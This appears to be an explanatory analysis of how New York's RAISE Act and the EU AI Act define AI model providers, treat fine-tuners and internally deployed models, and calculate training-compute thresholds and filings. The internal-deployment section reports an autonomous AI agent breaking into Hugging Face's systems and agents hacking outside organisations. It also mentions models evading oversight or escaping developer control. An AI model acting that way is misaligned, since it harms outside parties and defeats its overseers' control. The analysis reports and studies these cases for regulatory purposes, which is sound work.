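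Consortia are harder to classify under both laws. The Commission's guidelines say that the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. New York's definition of a person includes joint ventures, so a consortium can be a frontier developer, but it is unclear whose revenue counts. Suppose five firms, each with $400 million in sales, own equal shares of a joint company with no sales. The relevant revenue is zero if the joint company is the developer and no member controls it, but $2 billion if the developer is the five firms acting in concert. New York's law does not specify which reading applies.

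### Customers and foreign suppliers

A firm that only rents access to a model is neither a frontier developer nor the model's provider. But if it builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU, it may become the provider of an AI system, which has separate duties. When a developer uploads a model to a website that hosts models for download, the developer is the provider, not the website.

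Being based abroad does not exempt a developer from either law. As the National Law Review notes, New York's test is where someone develops, deploys or operates the model, not where the company has its headquarters. A provider from outside the EU has the same duties as a European one and must generally appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there.

Identifying the provider is harder when a foreign model enters the EU inside another company's product. Suppose a Canadian laboratory licenses its model to a Brazilian software firm, which builds it into a translation service and sells the service in Spain. Under the Commission's reading, the model reaches the EU market when the service does, and the laboratory is the model's provider even though it has sold nothing in Europe. If the laboratory has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal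 way" and the Brazilian firm still sells the service there, the Brazilian firm becomes the provider instead.

This rule ensures that someone is responsible for every general-purpose model on the European market, but it may be a small firm that didn't train the model and doesn't know how much computing power went into it. If training the model took more than 10^25 operations, the Brazilian firm would have to notify the Commission and take on safety duties that it has little means of fulfilling. In practice, the rule gives firms a strong reason to respect the laboratory's exclusion.

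### Open models and universities

A developer that publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it is still a provider under the EU's AI Act. The Act excuses it from preparing technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

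These exemptions apply only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's design and use. A licence limited to research, or one that requires large companies to obtain separate permission, does not qualify. A model also does not qualify if people can use it only on the developer's own website and the site charges for access or shows advertisements. The exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer must notify the Commission about a model above 10^25 operations even if it plans to give the model away.

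New York has no exemption for open models. Publishing the weights lets third parties copy the model, which is one of the Act's examples of deployment. People who download the model and run it unchanged are not frontier developers, because they have not trained anything.

New York's Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A university that trained a frontier model and sold access to it would probably lose the exemption for that activity. A university in Boston that ran part of its training in New York would not be exempt at all. It would have to register if its revenue exceeded $500 million, which is not unusual for a large university with hospitals.

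Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development, whatever type of institution develops them. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the research organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads the exemption narrowly, because a model with any second purpose does not meet the "sole purpose" requirement. Pistillo also cites the view that the exemption ends when a developer releases the model publicly. A university that posted a model online could still argue that it had not placed the model on the market because it was not engaged in a commercial activity.

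### Firms that modify someone else's model

Far more companies adapt existing models than train new ones. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The AI Act does not say when a firm that does this, a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the resulting model. The Commission's position is that it does so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide it uses a fraction:

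a modifier becomes a provider if its own training compute > one third of the original model's training compute

The Commission chose a fraction because a given modification takes more computation on a larger model. Training on the same thousand documents takes about ten times as many operations for a model with ten times as many parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore cover trivial changes to large models but miss thorough changes to small ones.

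The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and says the rule is mainly for the future. Compute is also a weaker guide for modifications than for new models. A firm can use a tiny fraction of the original compute to undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. This could affect risk significantly but would fall below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a firm as a provider.

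If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses one of its own thresholds instead. The limit becomes a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

A modifier that passes the limit takes on duties only for what it has changed, such as documenting the modification and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the safety duties. A firm that used 4.5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 would have to notify the Commission, although its own training was less than half the usual threshold.

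The rule can also mean that no one has to notify the Commission about a powerful model. Suppose the original developer used 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold for systemic risk, and another firm modifies the model using 2 × 10^24 more. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold. But the second firm used less than a third of the original compute, so the guideline does not make it a provider, and the first firm's own model was below the threshold.

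New York has no separate rule for modifiers, so a firm that modifies a model is covered only if it meets the definition of a frontier developer. In the EU, the limit for a modifier is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If a firm fine-tunes a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the limit is about 1.7 × 10^26. A firm that used 10^24 would be at less than a hundredth of that and would not be a provider. Even if it did not know how much computing power the original training used, it would be below the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10^24.

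The result is less certain in New York. The fine-tuned model is itself a frontier model, because the Act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, and the total is 5.01 × 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning is also a form of training, so the firm has arguably "trained" a frontier model. But the definition of a developer also depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The firm used 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, so on the natural reading it is not a developer.

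A regulator could instead argue that the condition refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run, and that the firm met them by building on a model that already did. This reading is strained because the firm did not use the other 5 × 10^26 operations in any ordinary sense. It would also turn every firm that lightly adapts a frontier model into a frontier developer. Still, the National Law Review advises that fine-tuning and material modifications need closer assessment, and a firm with revenue above $500 million would be wise to ask DIGIT.

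With other figures, the two laws can give opposite answers:

| Original training | Modification by another firm | EU limit | Provider in the EU? | Frontier developer in New York, on the natural reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^26 | No | No |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Unknown, systemic risk | 4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |

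In the last row, the modifier would no longer be a provider if the original developer disclosed that it had used 5 × 10^26 operations, because the modifier's limit would rise about fiftyfold. A developer that withholds this figure can therefore create duties for its customers, who have good reason to press for it or make a defensible estimate.

Many customers fine-tune a model through the original developer's API and never hold the weights. The Commission suggests that in such cases, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the original developer has modified the model.

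### Models that stay inside the company

The hardest question in 2026 has been how to treat models that a developer uses but never releases. In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) called it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's technical report later attributed the broadest confirmed role to a research model that existed only inside the company. If the EU's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, it is unclear whether they applied to that model.

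The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reads this exclusion together with the Act's definition of a provider and concludes that there is substantial room to dispute whether the Act's duties cover pre-market testing. It traces the problem to legislators who pictured a finished, static product.

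Pistillo argues that the Act covers models used in-house. The Act's recitals, its opening explanatory passages, state that a provider who builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU. A laboratory can do little with a bare model until engineers connect it to code, tools and computers, which makes it part of a system. Pistillo adds that excluding in-house models would be perverse, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable general ones.

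The best argument against this is in the same recital, which says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines apply the converse, counting internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

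Much therefore depends on what counts as "essential". A model that only sorts a laboratory's expense claims is not essential, but one that writes most of the code for the laboratory's commercial products appears to be. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. An experimental model that escapes during a test is the hardest case, because testing before release is close to what the research exclusion describes.

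Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has defended the law by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission's guidelines start that cycle at the main pretraining run. But as Pistillo notes, whether the Act covers internal deployment at all is a separate question from which duties apply to a covered model before its release. Virkkunen's answer works for a model that the company will eventually sell, but it does not settle whether the Act covers one that the company will never sell.

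The life-cycle approach narrows the gap, however. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one pretraining run as the same model, so they also cover a secret variant of a model already on the market. A model from a new pretraining run may not be covered if the company supplies it to nobody and does not need it for its products.

The Commission now faces this question in practice. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future ones.

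American state laws cover internal use more directly. In New York, a large developer must register whether or not it intends to release its model. Its published safety framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the developer must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California imposes similar duties on internal use.

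These summaries can arrive late because current guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each quarter to file them. An assessment made in early January might not reach the regulator until the end of April. According to Pistillo, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Under this filing schedule, New York would have learned of the risks before the public release, but well after employees had begun using the model.

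Kwon and Casper also criticise both states for leaving "extensively" undefined, which largely lets developers decide when the duty begins. They add that neither state requires developers to hand over the underlying test results with their summaries or provides for independent verification.

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that, according to Huxiu, includes development itself as a trigger and requires annual outside audits, although its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. Huxiu expects legislators eventually to create a category of "quasi-provider", with duties during training and testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, took a weaker approach. Kwon and Casper found that it would let regulators demand a developer's code, data and model weights, but that they could enforce it only after the developer released a system. Regulators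 would also need to know already which companies to investigate, and they would see no outward sign of a model used only internally.

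## Calculating whether a model crosses the compute threshold

A company that knows it would be the responsible party still has to work out whether its model crosses the threshold. Clusters don't normally keep a running total of operations, so the company has to estimate the total. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found that the industry had no standard method for this.

In July 2025 the European Commission described two methods for calculating a model's compute in an annex to its guidelines, one based on the chips and the other on the model's design. Providers may use either, or a method of their own, if they document their assumptions. New York's Act prescribes no method, so a developer there can reasonably use the same formulas, but it has to decide for itself whether to count several kinds of computation that the Act does not mention.

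### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations one chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve on average, and time is in seconds. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

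50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

The model passes New York's threshold of 10^26 on the 58th day. If the developer adds or removes chips during the run, it applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

A developer can find how many chips ran, and for how long, in its job logs and rental invoices. The manufacturer's datasheet lists the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that trains in 8-bit but uses the 16-bit speed will report about half the true total.

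Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. In the example above, that range gives totals from 5.2 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26, and the model crosses the threshold only if utilisation exceeds 38.6 per cent. An inspector should ask for logs from the whole run and check what they measure. Some monitoring tools record the share of time a chip was busy, which can be close to 100 per cent even when the chip is running at less than half of its peak speed.

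*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for legal and other professional work, applies the Commission's formula stage by stage. In the first stage, the developer ran 128 Nvidia B200 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, for 1,021,968 seconds. At 85 per cent utilisation, that comes to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Later stages, including the computation used to score the model's answers during reinforcement learning, bring the total for the larger model to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

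The 85 per cent figure is well above the usual range, and the developer took it from training a smaller version of the model. Assuming 30 per cent throughout would have cut the total by more than half. But even perfect utilisation would give only 7.1 × 10^23, about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25, so this training falls below the threshold whatever utilisation is assumed.

### Counting from the model's design

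The architecture method needs only two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

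The formula applies to large, dense transformers. The transformer is the design behind most current language models, and "dense" means that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Erben and colleagues advise counting only these active parameters. If the model above had 2 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion were active, counting all of them would give 4.8 × 10^26, five times the correct figure.

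The formula also leaves out computation that grows with the length of the passage a model processes at once. The Commission treats it as negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage. Practically every modern language model meets that condition, so it does not identify models trained on very long passages, for which the omitted computation can be substantial.

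The parameter count comes from the model's configuration file, and the token count from logs of the data supplied during training. Developers often train on the same data repeatedly, so the size of the data set is not enough to give the token count. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. Its training compute was about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above the EU's marker for general-purpose models. Counting the data only once would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

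Reinforcement learning needs its own count, since the model writes the answers that it then trains on. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts the tokens in both the prompts and the answers, because the model processes both. Writing an answer costs about two operations per parameter per token, on top of the six for training on it. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated 3 trillion tokens and trained on them all, this stage would add:

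8 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a tenth of the original run, and it brings the total to about 1.06 × 10^26. A developer who counted only the original run would wrongly conclude that the model was below New York's threshold.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent. That advice is now outdated, because later training can use a much larger share. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model after pretraining. Generating training examples can also take far more compute than training on them. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, choosing each practice move took about 500 times as many operations as training on it.

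### Checking one method against the other

Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on the chips used and the other on the model's design, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They proposed requiring developers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the chip-based estimate were 1.2 × 10^26 and the design-based estimate were 8.6 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be about 1.02 × 10^26. The Commission did not adopt this proposal and accepts a single estimate.

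The hardware and architecture estimates are not always independent, even when they match. Engineers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the number of parameters, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. Putting that figure into the hardware formula reproduces the architecture estimate, including any mistake in the parameter count.

Performance counters in the chips provide a more independent check, but they include recomputation (repeating some operations to save memory). The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out. Repeating the whole prediction step adds two operations to the usual six per parameter per token, so the counters' total could be a third higher than the one the provider has to report.

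### Which computation counts

The same model can have two correct compute totals under EU law, because the Commission counts computation differently for the 10^25 threshold and the lower marker of 10^23. For the threshold, its general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the marker, it counts only computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters.

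New York's total, in the text published by the New York State Senate, includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The Act does not address most of the other cases:

| Computation | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | New York, for the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
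| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | Act is silent |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Act is silent |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Need not count | Act is silent |
| Training models that the developer merges into this one | Counts | Act is silent |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Need not count | Act is silent |
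| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | Act is silent |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 private samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the computation for all 100, because the developer needed them all to find those 10. If a whole data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, the developer doesn't have to count the computation. Developers therefore need to record what each computing job was for.

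Counting exploratory work can more than double a compute estimate. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a project to train models entirely on synthetic data. The project used 16,044 chip-hours, of which about 6,145 went on producing the final data and the rest on exploratory work. The developers had not recorded utilisation for every job, so they assumed 20 per cent and estimated 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP for the final data. Including the exploratory work would raise the figure to about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

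The estimate left out calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that produced some of the early training examples. A developer in this position cannot measure Google's hardware but can still calculate a rough upper limit. Gemini generated about 83 million tokens for the project. Even if it used a trillion parameters for each token, generating them would have taken about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, less than 4 per cent of the estimate for the final data.

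The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the compute total because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public material. But a developer just above the threshold could apparently lower its total by publishing the synthetic data it had generated. Erben and colleagues would have left out all reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list generating synthetic data among the activities that count.

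Merging means combining the parameters of several models into one. The Commission counts the compute used to train each of the original models but does not specify what to do when they were built from the same base model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations, makes two specialised versions with 1.5 × 10^24 more each, and merges them. Counting the base model's compute twice gives a total of 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold, while counting it once gives 9 × 10^24, which is under it. Erben and colleagues recommend counting it once, which seems right because the developer performed those operations only once.

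The Commission also counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer starts from. The larger Thomson model began as Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from another company, and its developer's total of 4.6 × 10^23 leaves out the compute used to train Qwen. The developer's own compute was therefore far below 10^25, but the finished model's total may not be. Whether the developer counts as the model's provider is a separate question that depends mainly on the one-third rule for modifiers.

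The ambiguity in New York's Act matters only when the disputed computation could put a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9.2 × 10^25 operations for training and reinforcement learning, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 more to generate private synthetic data. Counting the synthetic data brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26, which is above it. The developer could argue that generating data is preparation for the training run, not part of it. DIGIT could answer that the Act lists what the total "shall include" without excluding anything else. Until DIGIT issues a rule, a developer in this position should calculate the total both ways and ask DIGIT which one applies.

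### Estimating before training starts

Both laws can apply before a model reaches the compute threshold, so developers need to forecast whether it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before that run whether the model will exceed the threshold.

A developer can forecast training compute from the number of chips reserved, the planned schedule, utilisation in earlier runs, and the intended numbers of parameters and tokens. The forecast should also include the compute for planned reinforcement learning and, in the EU, for generating private synthetic data.

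Even if the forecast is below the threshold, an EU provider has to monitor the total throughout the model's life, because the provider's later training counts towards the same model. A model released at 9.2 × 10^24 operations would cross the EU threshold after two updates of 5 × 10^23 each.

### How much error matters

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. For a reported total of 2.3 × 10^25, the true total could lie between about 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25. The provider must document its method and the uncertainty.

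A provider that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 has to notify the Commission even though the true total could be 7.7 × 10^24, because the 30 per cent margin of error does not raise the threshold. The true total could be on either side of the threshold when the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. A provider whose estimate is just under the threshold should replace its assumptions with measurements as the run proceeds.

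New York's Act has no stated margin. The architecture estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 and the hardware estimate of 1.04 × 10^26 are only 8 per cent apart, less than the error to expect in either, yet they are on opposite sides of the threshold. Larger errors are common when someone has to guess utilisation or the number of tokens. If the true total could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, the results for New York are:

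| Estimate (FLOP) | Half the estimate | Twice the estimate | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| 9.6 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 | Uncertain |
| 1.04 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | Uncertain |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 | Yes |

If an estimate could be off by a factor of two, it is unclear whether the model crosses New York's threshold of 10^26 only when the estimate falls between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. A company with an estimate of 2 × 10^25 doesn't need to refine it for New York's purposes, because even double that figure is below the threshold. A company with an estimate near 10^26 can improve its records, or it can treat itself as covered and avoid a dispute.

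### How outsiders estimate compute

Outsiders use the same formulas with less information. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, publishes estimates for many of them. When a developer discloses the number of parameters and training tokens, the architecture method gives a fairly precise estimate. Erben and colleagues put the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which corresponds to training on 15.6 trillion tokens.

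Erben and colleagues also had to estimate the compute used for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Meta had published the number of training steps, about 9,000. They guessed that each step used 16,000 examples of roughly 1,000 tokens, which gives about 3.5 × 10^23 operations. This is around 1 per cent of the pretraining compute, so even a large error in the guess would hardly change the total.

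The pretraining figure is plausible when checked with the hardware method. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, which at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a leading training run.

The range is much wider for a secretive developer. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, whose peak speed is 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If an outsider knew nothing else and assumed 20 per cent utilisation for 60 days, the total would be 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At 60 per cent for 120 days, it would be 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, six times as much. Most of this range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but some is below it. The whole range is below New York's threshold of 10^26, so an outsider could rule out that the model crossed it without knowing the exact training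 time or utilisation.

Many models are close enough to a threshold for this uncertainty to matter. When the Commission issued its guidelines in 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

If a developer discloses neither its hardware nor its model's size, outsiders can try to infer training compute from test scores. Erben and colleagues suggest this as a way to find models whose developers should have notified the Commission. The method assumes that models with similar scores needed similar amounts of compute, so it would probably have overestimated the compute used to train Anthropic's more efficient 2026 models.

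## What a registrant files and what the public can see

A developer that finds its model is above New York's threshold files a disclosure statement about the company. The statement doesn't include computing power, revenue or the name of any model, and the developer doesn't have to send the state its calculation. In the EU, a developer mainly sends its compute estimate, because the notification has to show that a particular model meets the legal condition.

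### New York's disclosure statement, item by item

Section 1428 of the Act, as published by the New York State Senate, first requires the developer to give its identity and every name under which it does business. DIGIT can use these to trace a product to the company responsible, which may trade under several brands. The developer must also give the addresses of its principal place of business and each New York office, so DIGIT knows where to send legal papers. This information takes minutes to supply and most of it is already public, so a leak would do little harm. The addresses don't have to include data centres, so they may not show where the developer trains its models.

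Private companies must disclose much more about their owners than public ones. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of the developer, and anyone who did so in the previous five years. If the company is publicly traded, the statement must list only those who own 50 per cent or more.

If an investment fund owns 12 per cent of a private laboratory, the laboratory has to name the fund. If the laboratory later lists its shares on a stock exchange and the fund keeps its stake, the laboratory no longer has to name it in the next statement. In most listed companies nobody owns half the shares, so the list would be empty. US securities law already makes most holders of more than 5 per cent of a listed company identify themselves publicly, so less information is lost than the empty list suggests.

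The two rules overlap for subsidiaries. A laboratory wholly owned by a listed company is itself privately held, so on a literal reading it must file both lists. Both would name the parent. The Act doesn't define "beneficially own", so it is unclear whether the longer list must also name a fund that holds 6 per cent of the parent's shares.

The list of owners helps DIGIT work out whose revenue counts towards the $500 million, and shows whether a foreign government or a rival laboratory has a large stake. It won't show every kind of influence, since a company that supplies most of a laboratory's chips could have great power over it without owning any shares. For a start-up that has raised money in several rounds, the list is probably the most expensive item to prepare, because its lawyers must reconstruct five years of shareholdings. A leak would embarrass investors who value privacy and show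 rivals who is financing the company, but it would not help anyone misuse a model.

Finally, the developer names three contacts, who may have to answer enquiries from DIGIT or other government bodies. DIGIT needs someone who will answer the phone if, for example, it hears on a Sunday that a model has escaped its developer's control. The developer only has to keep the names current. But if the names leaked, an impostor could pose as the regulator and ask the contacts for confidential details.

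Governor Hochul had complained that the first version of the Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The final version is fairly specific about the statement, but it also requires "all the information required by the office". DIGIT could rely on those words to add a field for training compute. A developer would reply that they refer only to the items the Act then lists. DIGIT would have a stronger legal basis if it made a rule under its separate power to consider additional reporting requirements.

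### When to file and what it costs

The Act has no grace period, so a company that already meets the revenue threshold should file before it starts to train its first frontier model. For a company near the threshold, status in 2028 depends on revenue in 2027. The duty would apply from 1 January, but the company may not know its exact revenue until its accountants close the books, so it would be wise to prepare the filing in December.

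Registrants must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. A laboratory that files in December 2026 and takes on a new 8 per cent investor in March 2027 would probably have to renew then. The Act doesn't define a material change or set a deadline for reporting one. The departure of one of the three contacts ought to count, since DIGIT needs current contact details.

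Registrants also pay the cost of administering the Act, which the Department of Financial Services divides among them in "pro rata shares". The Act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or the number of registrants. According to Finance.ua, a Ukrainian financial news site, the state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act, to cover computer systems and staff. If the department recovered that sum in one year from eight registrants, an equal split would cost each $1.3 million. If it divided the sum by revenue, and the eight had combined revenue of $800 billion, a company with revenue of $600 million would pay $7,800.

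If a company's compute estimate is close to 10^26, registering out of caution would cost it very little under the revenue formula. Under an equal split, registering could cost more than a million dollars a year, which gives the company a reason to argue that its model is below the threshold.

### DIGIT and its portal

DIGIT is a new office with few staff of its own. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, became deputy director for the RAISE Act in September 2026. He is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to WRFA, a community radio station in western New York, staff from elsewhere in the department with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the state planned to hire more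 people. Finance.ua noted that the state had not announced the office's eventual size.

A handful of people can manage the register, because few companies qualify and the statements are short. Judging the companies' safety documents takes more expertise. A new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

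According to the National Law Review, a company registers by setting up access to the RAISE Portal, confirming that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submitting the statement. Confirming authority makes it harder for an outsider to file a false statement in a company's name. The portal opened 52 days before the registration deadline, which is enough time to collect names and addresses but may be tight for a company with a complicated ownership history.

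The National Law Review also advises companies to write a "coverage memorandum" that records how they classified their models, what they assumed about computing power, how much revenue their affiliates had, and what connects them to New York. This memorandum would be far more useful to DIGIT than the disclosure statement because it would show how a company decided whether it had to register, even if it decided not to. The Act doesn't require companies to write or file one.

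### Where information about models goes

New York collects information about models through duties separate from registration, and much of it never enters the register. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a report on its website giving the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to state the model's training compute, size or training data.

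Developers may remove details from the documents they publish if necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without giving the secret away, and keep the full text for five years. The Act doesn't expressly require them to show that text to DIGIT.

| Document | Who receives it | What the public sees |
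|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statement | DIGIT | The developer's name on a list. The Act bars DIGIT from including the contacts |
| New York report on a new model | Anyone who visits the developer's website | Everything except redactions |
| New York safety framework | Anyone who visits the developer's website | Everything except redactions |
| New York summaries of risks from internal use | DIGIT | Nothing, normally |
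| New York incident reports | DIGIT | Anonymised, combined information in a yearly report |
| EU notification | The AI Office | The model on a published list |
| EU technical documentation | The AI Office, on request | Nothing, normally |

It is unclear how much of the disclosure statement will stay private. The Act tells DIGIT to leave only the contacts out of its published list, so DIGIT could arguably publish the owners and addresses. A journalist could also request the whole statement under the state's freedom of information law. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from that law, but not disclosure statements. The freedom of information law's general exceptions, such as those for trade secrets and personal privacy, might cover part of a statement, but a private laboratory's list of investors could still become public.

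In October 2026, two legislators introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, which would require developers to file more information with DIGIT. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that developers would have to file quarterly reports on how much of their AI research they have automated, including whether they use existing models to speed up the development of new ones. They would also have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk. The bill would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, including well-funded laboratories with few customers, which the current revenue test leaves out.

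### What the EU notification contains

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to show that its model meets the condition for notification. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must send its compute estimate, the method behind it and supporting documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office can then check the calculation, which DIGIT can't do from the items listed in New York's Act.

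A provider can choose which secrets it hands over by choosing how to calculate its training compute. A calculation based on the model's design discloses the model's size and the amount of training data, while one based on the hardware includes figures from which a rival could estimate what the training run cost and how efficient the developer's engineers are.

It is harder to keep a single figure back, because the architecture formula ties compute, parameters and tokens together. If a document gave the compute as 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the data as 40 trillion tokens, a reader could recover the size of a dense model:

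parameters ≈ (9.6 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^11, or 400 billion

A regulator that promises to keep a model's size confidential therefore has to avoid publishing both of the other numbers.

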